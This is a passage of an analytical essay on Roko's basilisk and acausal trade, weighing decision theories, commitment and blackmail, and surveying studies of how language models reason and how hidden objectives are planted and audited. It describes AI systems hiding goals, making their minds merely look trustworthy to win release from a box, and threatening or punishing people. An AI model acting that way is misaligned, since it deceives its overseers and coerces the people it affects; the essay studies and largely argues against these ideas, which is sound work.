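Unlike the hitchhiker, the system also has to act on a policy that would have been good before the system existed, from a point of view it never had. The hitchhiker was already in the desert when the driver judged her honesty, and she only has to do what she would have wanted to promise there.

### Systems designed to reward their builders

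The builders could avoid all this by giving the system the goal of rewarding everyone on a list that includes them. This requires only ordinary causation, because the builders' work produces the goal and the goal produces the reward, much as investors fund a company and later collect dividends.

Shareholders, however, can go to court if a company refuses to pay them. A superintelligence might be beyond the reach of any court, so payment would depend on whether its builders could give it the goal they intended and make that goal last. They would first have to solve the alignment problem, at least for this one goal.

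If the builders of a system can make it reward them, people have a good selfish reason to be among those builders. They may also have a reason to hurry if a rival group is working on a system that would reward only its own members. But the rivals can reason the same way, and if both groups speed up equally, neither gains an advantage and both lose time to work on alignment, which they need if anyone is to get a reward.

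Most people are not builders. The woman who gives $1,000 to an AI company gets a reward only if the builders put her on the list. This is another two-stage game, because once the builders have her money, leaving her off the list means more for everyone else. She could protect herself with a contract or by buying shares, but then she is making an ordinary investment. If she buys the shares from another investor, she may not speed up AI at all.

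The same repair makes the threat rather odd, because a system that punishes people for not building it would exist only if somebody decided to build one. The usual reason to build one is fear that someone else will do it first. If nobody else is trying to, the safest course is not to build it.

### A reputation to protect

A system might also pay because it wants others to trust it later. Suppose it plays the reward version of the game repeatedly, and nobody helps it again after it refuses to pay. Let δ be the chance of another round after each one. If the system always pays, it can expect a total of 3 ÷ (1 − δ). If it refuses, it gets 5 and then nothing. Paying is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more, and above 0.4 even a selfish system that follows CDT will pay.

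But nobody can help to create the system a second time, so its reputation would have to matter for something else, such as trade with people or with other powerful AI systems. This is plausible if the system has rivals or needs human cooperation. It is much less plausible if the system has taken over the world, because it would then probably have little use for a good reputation, like the farmer in Gauthier's story who is retiring to Florida. That is also the case in which its rewards and punishments would be most extreme.

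Rewarding its creators also may not give the system the right reputation. Other parties would want to know whether it kept its agreements, and they might learn more from how it treated a supplier last year than from a gift to people who had guessed that it would be grateful. If it wanted to be known for treating people decently, punishing those who had advised caution would be a poor way to earn that reputation. A concern for reputation therefore gives people some reason to expect fair treatment whether or not they hurried to build the system.

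### Simulated copies

Some versions of the argument use copies to give living people a causal reason to help. Suppose the system will run nine accurate simulations of the woman, each facing the choice she faced, and will reward every copy that helps. If she cannot tell whether she is the original or a copy, she might put the chance that she is a copy at nine in ten. A copy that helps causes its own reward, because the system observes its choice. With the payoffs above, she expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 units, from helping. Even a follower of CDT could accept this reasoning, which resembles Neal's argument for taking one box when the predictor uses a simulation.

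This gives the woman a reason to help if she expects the system to run the copies, but it does not give the system a reason to run them. The real woman decided long ago whether to help. Nine simulations and nine rewards would not change that, and they would use more resources than one reward. A system might simulate the past for some other purpose, such as studying history, but then it has no obvious reason to reward the copies that help.

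If a person today could simulate the future system in full, the system might not be able to tell whether it was the real one or the simulation. If it was the simulation, its decision to pay would cause the person to help, so even a system that followed causal decision theory (CDT) might have reason to pay. This argument assumes that a person can accurately simulate a superintelligence.

The possibility of being a simulated copy is also a strange reason to hurry. If the woman is a copy, the system already exists and her help does not bring it any closer. By her own estimate, there is only a one in ten chance that the system is still to be built and her work could speed it up. The system could also reward copies for being careful just as easily as for speeding up AI.

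### What language models say about decision theory

Companies and researchers have begun to test how language models reason about these problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created the largest set of questions, DTBench. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test capability and have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 have no correct answers and ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

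Oesterheld and his colleagues found that more capable models tend to favour EDT more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation.

A model that favours EDT may or may not pay someone who has already helped it, because ordinary EDT recommends against paying and updateless EDT may recommend it. The researcher Emery Cooper reviewed 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully favour the EDT answer. Ordinary EDT gives a different answer from FDT and updateless EDT on only two of them. Cooper left out some other questions because they measure more than the model's preference between theories. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program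 will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a model could say no simply because it saw nothing to warn her about.

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour as well as opinions. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each level. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and always cooperated once it passed a point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Gemini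 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

These are signs that many current models take account of a link between their own choice and another player's. But both players in a prisoner's dilemma choose without knowing what the other has done, whereas the future system would know, and that knowledge stops a follower of ordinary EDT from paying.

The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* asked models which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100. This is the best evidence so far that a future system might approve of rewarding its helpers, though endorsing a theory in conversation is easier than giving up resources because of it.

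The note's main experiment shows that training can change such opinions. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model answered each problem 16 times, and the researchers scored every answer against the other 15 and reinforced those that did better than average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages −0.07 points. Each defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though the model would score 1 every time if it always cooperated and 0 if it always defected.

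After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on this exact game, but they expect similar, perhaps weaker, pressures when models learn by dealing with one another. Anyone counting on a reward from a future system would therefore have to guess how its makers will train it, as well as which theory today's models prefer.

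## Whether people can know enough about the system for its promise to bind them

Even an updateless superintelligence has reason to reward its helpers only if their help depends on whether it will keep its promise. If they would help a system that breaks its promise just as readily, keeping the promise wastes resources.

Suppose Alice and Bob, the woman and the later program in LessWrong's explanation of the basilisk, face the payoffs of the two-stage game, and Alice can read Bob's source code. Bob gains 5 units if Alice helps him and loses 2 if he rewards her.

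1. Alice works out what the program will do when it learns that she helped.
2. If it will pay, she helps. If it won't, she holds back.
3. A program that pays therefore ends up with 3 units, and a program that doesn't pay ends up with 0.
4. Bob is updateless and knows all this, so he pays.

Now suppose Alice cannot read the code. She has a general idea of what such programs are like and thinks Bob will probably pay, but she would think so whichever program he was. If she helps, a program that pays gets 3 and a program that doesn't gets 5. If she holds back, both get 0. Bob can't lose by keeping the 2 units, so he keeps them. He is the same program as when Alice could read the code, and only her knowledge of him has changed.

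Alice needs more than a correct opinion about whether Bob will pay. If she knows only that nine in ten programs like Bob pay, she will be right 90% of the time by assuming that they all do. But she will also help the one in ten that don't, and any program could stop paying without losing her help.

### Being believed is cheaper than paying

Yudkowsky relied on this condition when he explained on Reddit in 2014 why he thought Roko's basilisk did not work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, reprints his statement. Yudkowsky first objected that following through on the threat would use resources, but conceded that any theory that recommends cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also casts doubt on that objection. He then discussed what each side would have to know.

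He wrote that a blackmailing AI would much rather have you believe its threat than spend resources carrying it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best when her opponent trusts her to return his cooperation, cooperates, and is then betrayed. The opponent needs to know her very well to be confident that she won't betray him. The basilisk's betrayal would be not carrying out the torture it had threatened.

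Even when two agents are trying to cooperate, Yudkowsky's own decision theory allows them to do so only if they know certain things about each other. He thought that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target for this sort of blackmail, even on purpose. Two AI systems with detailed knowledge of each other might manage to cooperate, but he saw no reason for a person to make that effort just to give a blackmailer an incentive to hurt her. He said there were other obstacles, but wouldn't describe them in case his reasoning about this one was flawed. His published argument doesn't depend on the undisclosed ones, which nobody else can evaluate.

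The same reasoning applies to promises, except that both sides have a motive to make the deal work, even though people lack the ability. A person is better off not understanding a threat of this kind, but she would be glad to understand a system that might reward her, and a system willing to do so would want her to understand it. Raemon argues that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count as modelling it, and would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying to make a specific deal with one.

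### Releasing an AI on a guess

Soares makes a similar argument about promises in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips, kept in a box by people who would release it in return for half the universe. Soares expects that a real superintelligence would outwit them, but he assumes for the sake of argument that it can't.

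The keepers study the AI without fully understanding it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will hand over their half. That gives them an expected 25% of the universe, which is more than they expect from the next AI someone builds, so they let it out. They would also have let out an AI that looked just as trustworthy but intended to keep everything.

| The keepers' rule | An AI that would share gets | An AI that would not share gets |
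|---|---|---|
| Release it on a 50% guess | Half the universe | The whole universe |
| Release it only if they can tell that it would share | Half the universe | Nothing |

Under the first rule, an honest AI gives up half the universe and gets nothing in return. An AI that understands this will not share, so the keepers' true expected share is zero rather than 25%.

The keepers don't need perfect judgement to change this. Suppose they judge any given AI correctly with probability *q*, and release it if they think it would share. An honest AI then gets *q* ÷ 2 of the universe on average and a dishonest one gets 1 − *q*, so an AI does better by being honest when *q* is above two thirds. If the keepers are right 60% of the time, an honest AI gets an average of 0.30 of the universe and a dishonest one gets 0.40. If they are right 80% of the time, the averages are 0.40 and 0.20.

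An AI that would share has a strong incentive to make its mind easy to read. Soares points out that it has an even stronger incentive to make its mind merely look easy to read. It might hide a trick that another superintelligence would notice and a human would not. It could then keep its bargains with the superintelligence and cheat the humans.

Supporters of the acceleration argument are in a weaker position than the keepers, because the system they want to please has no code yet. The argument also gives them reason to act on a guess. By the earlier calculation, a woman should give $1,000 to an AI company if the gift has more than a one in 10,000 chance of winning her a favour worth $10 million. Almost nothing she could learn about the system would bring her estimate below that threshold, so the system has almost no reason to reward her. A bigger prize makes this worse, because for a favour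 worth $10 billion she would give at any chance above one in ten million. The huge stakes make the argument persuasive, but they also let the system get people's help without keeping its promise.

One commenter on Soares's post accepts his reasoning about half the universe but rejects it for much smaller shares, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. The arithmetic supports the commenter. If honesty means giving up only a millionth of what the AI would otherwise have, it is worthwhile as long as it makes release about a millionth more likely. Soares considers an even smaller gift, a single star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. To refuse that, the AI would have to be nearly as certain that its honesty did not affect its keepers' decision as one is that 80 fair coins will not all land heads. He thinks a superintelligence could be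 that certain, because it could study its keepers and see that they had looked in the wrong place.

This is the least convincing part of his case because it requires extraordinary certainty about a human decision. But the commenter expects the small gift to go to the humans alive at the time, whether or not they helped, so the gift gives nobody a reason to hurry.

### Rough predictions

People make and keep promises without reading each other's source code. In Parfit's story, the driver only has to judge whether the hitchhiker is lying. Suppose Bob gains 5 units if Alice helps him, and then loses 2 if he pays her. Alice helps if she thinks he will pay, and she judges him correctly with probability *q*, whether or not he is a program that pays. Paying is then worth 3*q* to him on average and not paying is worth 5(1 − *q*), so he should pay if *q* is above 62.5%. If he has to pay only 0.1 units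 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 50.5%, just above chance.

Game theorists have studied how accurately a commitment must be observed for it to work. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observing the first player's move eliminate the advantage of committing to it. If the second player is already sure what the first will do, she will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error, so the first player can break the commitment unpunished. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If players can randomise and the errors are small, the first player can keep nearly all of the advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction on human players and found no support for it among experienced ones.

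A small cost of observing a commitment may weaken it more than a small error in observing it. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to see the first player's move, both players get the same payoffs as if the move were hidden.

Cooperation is more likely when one player can run the other's code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver with $100,000 who could let a company's AI manage her money. If the AI is honest, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If not, the company takes all her money. With no way to check, she leaves the money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a test environment and learn exactly what it will do, there is a stable outcome in which she usually tests it but sometimes trusts it without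 testing, and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

This depends on her learning what the AI will actually do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, studied a test that reveals only the odds. A lender can entrust $100,000 to a borrower's robot. An honest robot earns them $20,000 each, and a dishonest one steals the money. If the lender would trust a robot that is honest every time, she would also trust one that is honest 99% of the time, so the borrower has a reason to send that one instead. He can go on lowering the odds until the robot is honest five times in six, when lending is worth exactly nothing to her:

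5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0

At that point she cannot recover the $2,000 that the test costs. She stops testing, and without a test she does not lend.

She can sometimes avoid this if she can trust the robot with less, provided it can't tell how far she trusts it. But the paper also proves that learning only the odds never helps when the robot sees the other player's move before it acts. A future superintelligence would be in that position because it would have records of who had helped.

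To know that a system will act on its reasoning about whether to reward or punish people, a person would need to know a good deal about the rest of its mind. Some people who fear the basilisk reply that this reasoning is simple enough for a human to follow, so they don't need to understand most of the system's mind. But a system could work through the same reasoning and then ignore the conclusion.

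Rough prediction works between people because they have evidence from the person they are judging. The driver can watch the hitchhiker's face, and he has met other people. Nobody has that kind of evidence about a superintelligence that does not exist. People have only general theories about such systems, and each theory makes the same prediction about every system it covers.

### What the system could find out later

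The promise fails because people know too little about the superintelligence, even though it might learn a lot about them by reconstructing their beliefs from their messages, publications or brain scans. If these records show that a woman gave money after reading a blog post about grateful machines, the system learns that she would have given the same amount whatever it was going to do.

Soares argues that if a person really had worked out what a particular AI would do, this would leave traces that the AI could look for. If the AI found none, it could be more confident that she had guessed. Better records could therefore weaken her claim to have worked it out.

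### Reading a model's goals

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, could in principle give people the knowledge they lack. A commenter on Soares's post agrees that if people could reliably predict which AI systems would reward them and could build those systems, the systems would be keen to trade.

Researchers can already find some hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in its training, and challenged four teams to find its hidden goal. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

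In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd objectives in each of two models. One was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to defend the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. They found internal features that were on average between 5 and 22 times as active when a model was pursuing a planted objective as when answering ordinary questions. When they suppressed these features strongly enough, the behaviour disappeared. Suppressing them only while the model read the question had no effect.

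This is impressive control over a model's behaviour, but the researchers had planted the objectives themselves and knew which questions would bring them out. They also found the features by studying answers in which the models were already pursuing the objectives. Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence deciding whether to repay its helpers. Success with planted goals also may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on building such test models, cites research showing that how interpretable these models are depends strongly on how they were trained.

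Asking a model about its goals is even less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 22 yes-or-no questions to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and to a version of it trained to have a hidden objective like the one Marks and colleagues used. The ordinary model falsely confessed to several things, including having a hidden objective and having a goal it was not meant to disclose to users. The model's answers about itself were unreliable both before and after the training that gave it a hidden objective. People can't base a bargain on a model's answer if it says yes whether or not it has a hidden goal.

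These methods will probably improve, perhaps quickly. Soares thinks that by the time people could verify that an AI would keep such a bargain, they would no longer need it. "Gives people good things" is a simpler property to check for than "gives people good things because of a deal", so they could look for an AI with the simpler property and release that one. He may be overlooking that recognising a good system is easier than building one. But people who could recognise one reliably could keep rejecting candidates until they found it. Either way, they would have a reason to wait for better methods, because the system has no reason to keep a promise they can't check.

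Humans may be unable to predict a superintelligence, but a commenter on Raemon's post worries that this argument will no longer hold once other advanced AI systems exist. An AI adviser might be able to read its successor's code and tell people honestly whether it would keep its promise. People would then have to know whether to trust the adviser, which is the same problem applied to a less powerful system.

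### People who merely believe

The argument can influence people who know nothing about the system. Raemon wrote in 2023 that LessWrong's moderators heard about once a month from a new user frightened of Roko's basilisk or something like it. If people like this work on AI out of fear or hope, they may bring a superintelligence closer. A commenter on Raemon's post therefore asked why the system would need them to have any special knowledge. Torture might be worth the resources if it made people even slightly more likely to cooperate.

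People who help because they believe the promise would do so whether or not the system later keeps it. Suppose there are 300 such people. With the payoffs of the two-stage game, keeping the promise would be the better policy only if it raised the number of helpers above 500, so more than 200 additional people would have to help because the system really was going to keep its promise.

The commenter is right that a slight increase can be enough when rewarding people takes few resources. If each reward used a thousandth of a unit, one extra helper would justify rewarding all 301. But that helper would have to be someone who could distinguish a system that gives rewards from one that doesn't, and who would not have helped the second kind. Another thousand frightened believers would not count, because they would help either system.

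## Why a policy of refusing threats can stop them being made

Even if people could predict a future superintelligence well, it would also have to predict them before its threats were any use to it. In the two-stage game, the system gains 5 units if a woman helps and loses 2 if it punishes her for holding back. Suppose she would not help without a threat, and let *h* be the chance that a threat changes her mind. Threatening her is then worth

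5*h* − 2(1 − *h*) = 7*h* − 2

This is positive only if *h* is above two sevenths, or about 29%. If the system expects her to refuse, it expects to lose 2 units by threatening her. It gains by threatening only people who might give in, so being willing to give in to avoid harm makes a person a target for threats.

Yudkowsky made this objection to Roko in 2010. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because its target predicts it, without any message or other causal contact. Yudkowsky's rule was to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He called this an obvious equilibrium but admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally. He added that an aligned superintelligence could probably cancel out whatever people had done in response to real blackmail, so blackmailers would gain nothing.

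### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the sums using the example of a human blackmailer. She has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and a computer program that can publish it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program sends the victim a letter, then publishes the information unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program herself, so she starts it only if she is confident that the victim will pay.

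A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. A follower of FDT compares whole policies. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse and the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never gets the letter and loses nothing.

Now suppose the blackmailer recognises everyone who would pay, but has a probability *e* of mistaking a refuser for a payer. The expected losses are:

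Policy of paying: $1,000

Policy of refusing: *e* × $1,000,000

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equal |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pay |

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right about refusers more than 99.9% of the time. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which FDT recommends paying. This is probably a misprint for 0.11%, since refusing at 0.011% loses only $110.)

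More generally, refusing is better when the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm. In the two-stage game, the woman loses 1 unit if she helps and 10 if she is punished, so she should refuse if the system would wrongly threaten and punish fewer than one refuser in ten. The policy is least reliable against the most extreme threats, because the error rate then has to be much lower. If the system demands $1,000 and threatens something as bad for her as losing $10 billion, the rate has to be below one in ten million.

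The blackmailer has her own reason to be careful, because she gains $1,000 from each payer she threatens and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser. If half of her possible victims are refusers, she profits only if she mistakes fewer than 0.1% of the refusers for payers. If only one in 100 is a refuser, she can mistake almost 10% of the refusers for payers and still profit. A policy of refusing therefore gives less protection to a lone refuser among people who usually pay, unless the blackmailer can identify the refuser.

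A superintelligence that couldn't tell who would refuse would face a similar choice. It could profit by threatening everyone if more than two sevenths gave in, even though it would have to punish the rest. But if its records showed who would have refused whatever it threatened, it could save 2 units on each of them by leaving them alone.

### Retro-blackmail

Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves to refuse. But Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which a follower of CDT turns down the chance to bind itself.

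A researcher with a reputation for honesty has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, and will release it only if the code shows that the AI would pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

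The AI would do best to make itself refuse. The researcher could work out from the original code that it was going to do this, and would not release the virus. But an AI that follows CDT reasons as follows:

1. The researcher's prediction depends on the old code, and nothing I do now affects what that code shows.
2. If the prediction is that I will refuse, I am safe whether or not I rewrite myself.
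3. If the prediction is that I will pay, the virus is coming, and I would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.
4. I should therefore stay able to pay.

If the AI is certain that the researcher expects it to leave itself unchanged, it would even spend $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse threats. Other programs it might have chosen to become have the same weakness, because the researcher's copy was made before any of its choices. CDT can recommend that an agent bind itself against future predictions, but not against a prediction based on what the agent was like before it did so.

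Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but they don't work through this case using EDT. Instead, they show that an agent following EDT will pay someone who has made no threat. In their example, an AI owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the AI would respond to a request for $100 million. The researcher sends the request only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The researcher explains all of this in the request.

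Once the AI has received the request, paying would prove that there is no scandal. A follower of EDT therefore pays, though the payment prevents nothing. The average losses are:

Policy of paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Policy of refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse the threat, but someone who follows EDT might speed up AI because doing so seems like good news about her future, even if it does nothing to improve that future.

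### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky's rule works only if people can tell blackmail from trade. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick held, roughly, that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's choice worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

The normal and expected course of events is often unclear. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip one beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat.

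A promise to reward helpers has the same ambiguity. Suppose the system will give 10 units to everyone who helped and nothing to anyone else. If it would otherwise have given nobody anything, the promise is an offer, and it leaves people who don't help no worse off. If it would otherwise have given everyone 10 units, the promise is a threat to withhold them from people who don't help. In both cases, helpers end up with 9 units, after losing 1 by helping, and everyone else gets 0, so people can't tell the offer from the threat unless they know what the system would do if it had no interest in influencing them. A benevolent superintelligence would probably share its wealth widely, so its promise to reward only helpers would be closer to a threat than the same promise from a system that didn't care about people.

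Refusing can still deter a threat of this sort. A system that would have shared with everyone presumably wants people to have good things, so it loses something it values whenever it withholds a share. But refusing a real offer has no advantage. If the system would keep its promise, a woman who refuses gets 0 instead of 9, and the system gets 0 instead of 3. The argument for refusing threats therefore doesn't apply to the reward version of the acceleration argument.

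### Threateners who do not care about the answer

A policy of refusing can prevent a threat only if the threatener's decision to make it depends on how she expects people to respond. If the blackmailer were going to start her program whatever she predicted, FDT would recommend paying, because refusing would lose $1,000,000 without preventing the threat.

A superintelligence could be like this if it punished people for its own satisfaction. With the payoffs of the two-stage game, a purely selfish person should give in if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that such a system will punish her for holding back and spare her if she helps. But in most versions of the basilisk, the system makes threats to get people to help, so it has no reason to threaten people who would refuse.

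The threatener might instead try to commit itself before its targets do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before either notices, they crash.

Kokotajlo argues that agents who look only at future consequences are bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. The order in which they learn about each other is what matters, and it may differ from the order in which they come into existence.

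This gives people today an advantage. They can't observe the commitments of a system that doesn't exist yet, so they can decide to refuse its threats without facing a commitment first. The system, which will have records of them, may learn of their decision before it settles on a policy. They could lose this advantage by working out in detail what the system might commit itself to, which Yudkowsky told people not to do.

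The system could respond by committing itself before looking at the records. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that a superintelligence could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. The writer soon found a possibly fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the approach might prevent disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly. Using it against humanity would be a gamble, because a system that threatened everyone without checking how they would respond might have to punish billions of people and gain nothing.

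A commitment to resist bullying can also go wrong if the parties disagree about what bullying is. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing any unreasonable demand, but use different formulas for a fair deal. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

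For example, suppose they have 100 star systems to divide and will get nothing if they fight. The first AI wants as many as possible, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two thirds of the most it could want, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each is committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to about 117 and they go to war.

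Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he points out that an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by changing its code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he couldn't commit himself to anything.

### The case against FDT

FDT recommends refusing even when the letter has arrived and the victim knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls such recommendations insane. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

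The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. She made mistakes in only one of every trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what you did.

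Under FDT, you should take Left. Always taking Right costs you $100 every time, while always taking Left kills you once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that you can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each choice will bring, you should take the one that is best for you.

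Abram Demski, who had read a draft of MacAskill's critique, answered that the problem should specify how people come to face the boxes. If almost everyone whose policy is to take Left finds no bomb there, the problem's own probabilities make that a good policy. Another commenter noted that the answer depends on what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, you can safely follow the policy of taking Left unless you see a bomb there. The predictor will expect you to take Left, so a bomb will appear only if the predictor makes a mistake, and you can then take Right.

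*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the bomb to ransomware. Criminals lock a company's data and demand $100 to release it, but they lose money if the company refuses, so they attack only companies that they expect to pay. A company that always refuses will occasionally lose its data because the criminals have misjudged it. Critics judge refusing by what happens in that rare case, while defenders judge it as a policy across all cases. The post expresses doubt that the word "rational" settles who is right. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests a compromise in which refusing is a way of cooperating with your past self, and so doesn't have to follow from a theory of rational choice.

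Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases are compared. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Followers of FDT do better over a lifetime if they get fewer letters, but they would do worse in a world that punished people for following FDT. A commenter on a 2026 critique of FDT points out that, for any theory, someone could invent a world that punished its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which only the agent's behaviour matters, but they concede that they can't define fairness precisely.

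Schwarz gives another example, in which nobody punishes anyone. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he is glad to be alive and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable, even though he already exists.

The critics also object that FDT is incomplete, because it needs a way to decide when two physical systems are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only where an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles the matter. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also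 Wrong*, goes further and argues that FDT almost never gives a definite answer. He knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts it, although the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper presenting it, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

*Pragmatic FDT* leaves the general question unanswered. Its agent acts on a link between its decisions and something else in the world only if it can test that link and use it to its advantage. Otherwise, it follows CDT. A person today cannot test a link between her reasoning and a future superintelligence's, so this version of FDT would have her follow CDT when she thinks about the basilisk.

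The dispute matters less for the acceleration argument than it may seem. MacAskill and Schwarz think it is irrational to refuse once the threat has been made, but both accept that it can be useful to be someone who refuses. Nobody has yet received a threat from a future superintelligence, so people can still decide how they would respond. Since a system that follows CDT would not punish them, the threat is most worrying when the system is updateless and the person follows CDT.

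### What a follower of CDT can say

A woman who follows causal decision theory can't refuse on the grounds that refusing would mean the threat had never been made. If she is sure that the system will punish her for holding back and spare her if she helps, she helps, because she would lose 10 units by being punished and only 1 by helping. But she has other reasons to refuse.

One difference from retro-blackmail is that a person today can decide to refuse threats before the system exists. In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the code that the prediction depends on. A future superintelligence has no records yet, and what the person does now will affect the ones it eventually finds. If she thinks it would spare people who never give in to threats, she has an ordinary causal reason to become one of them and to leave evidence of it. This wouldn't help against a system that judged her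 only by what she was like before she decided.

She may also care about more than her own safety. Schwarz notes that a follower of CDT with a vengeful streak can deter blackmailers as well as a follower of FDT can, because she would prefer to refuse. In the two-stage game, she refuses even when punishment is certain if giving in would feel at least 9 units worse to her, on top of what she would lose by helping. She might feel that strongly about helping to build something that tortures other people.

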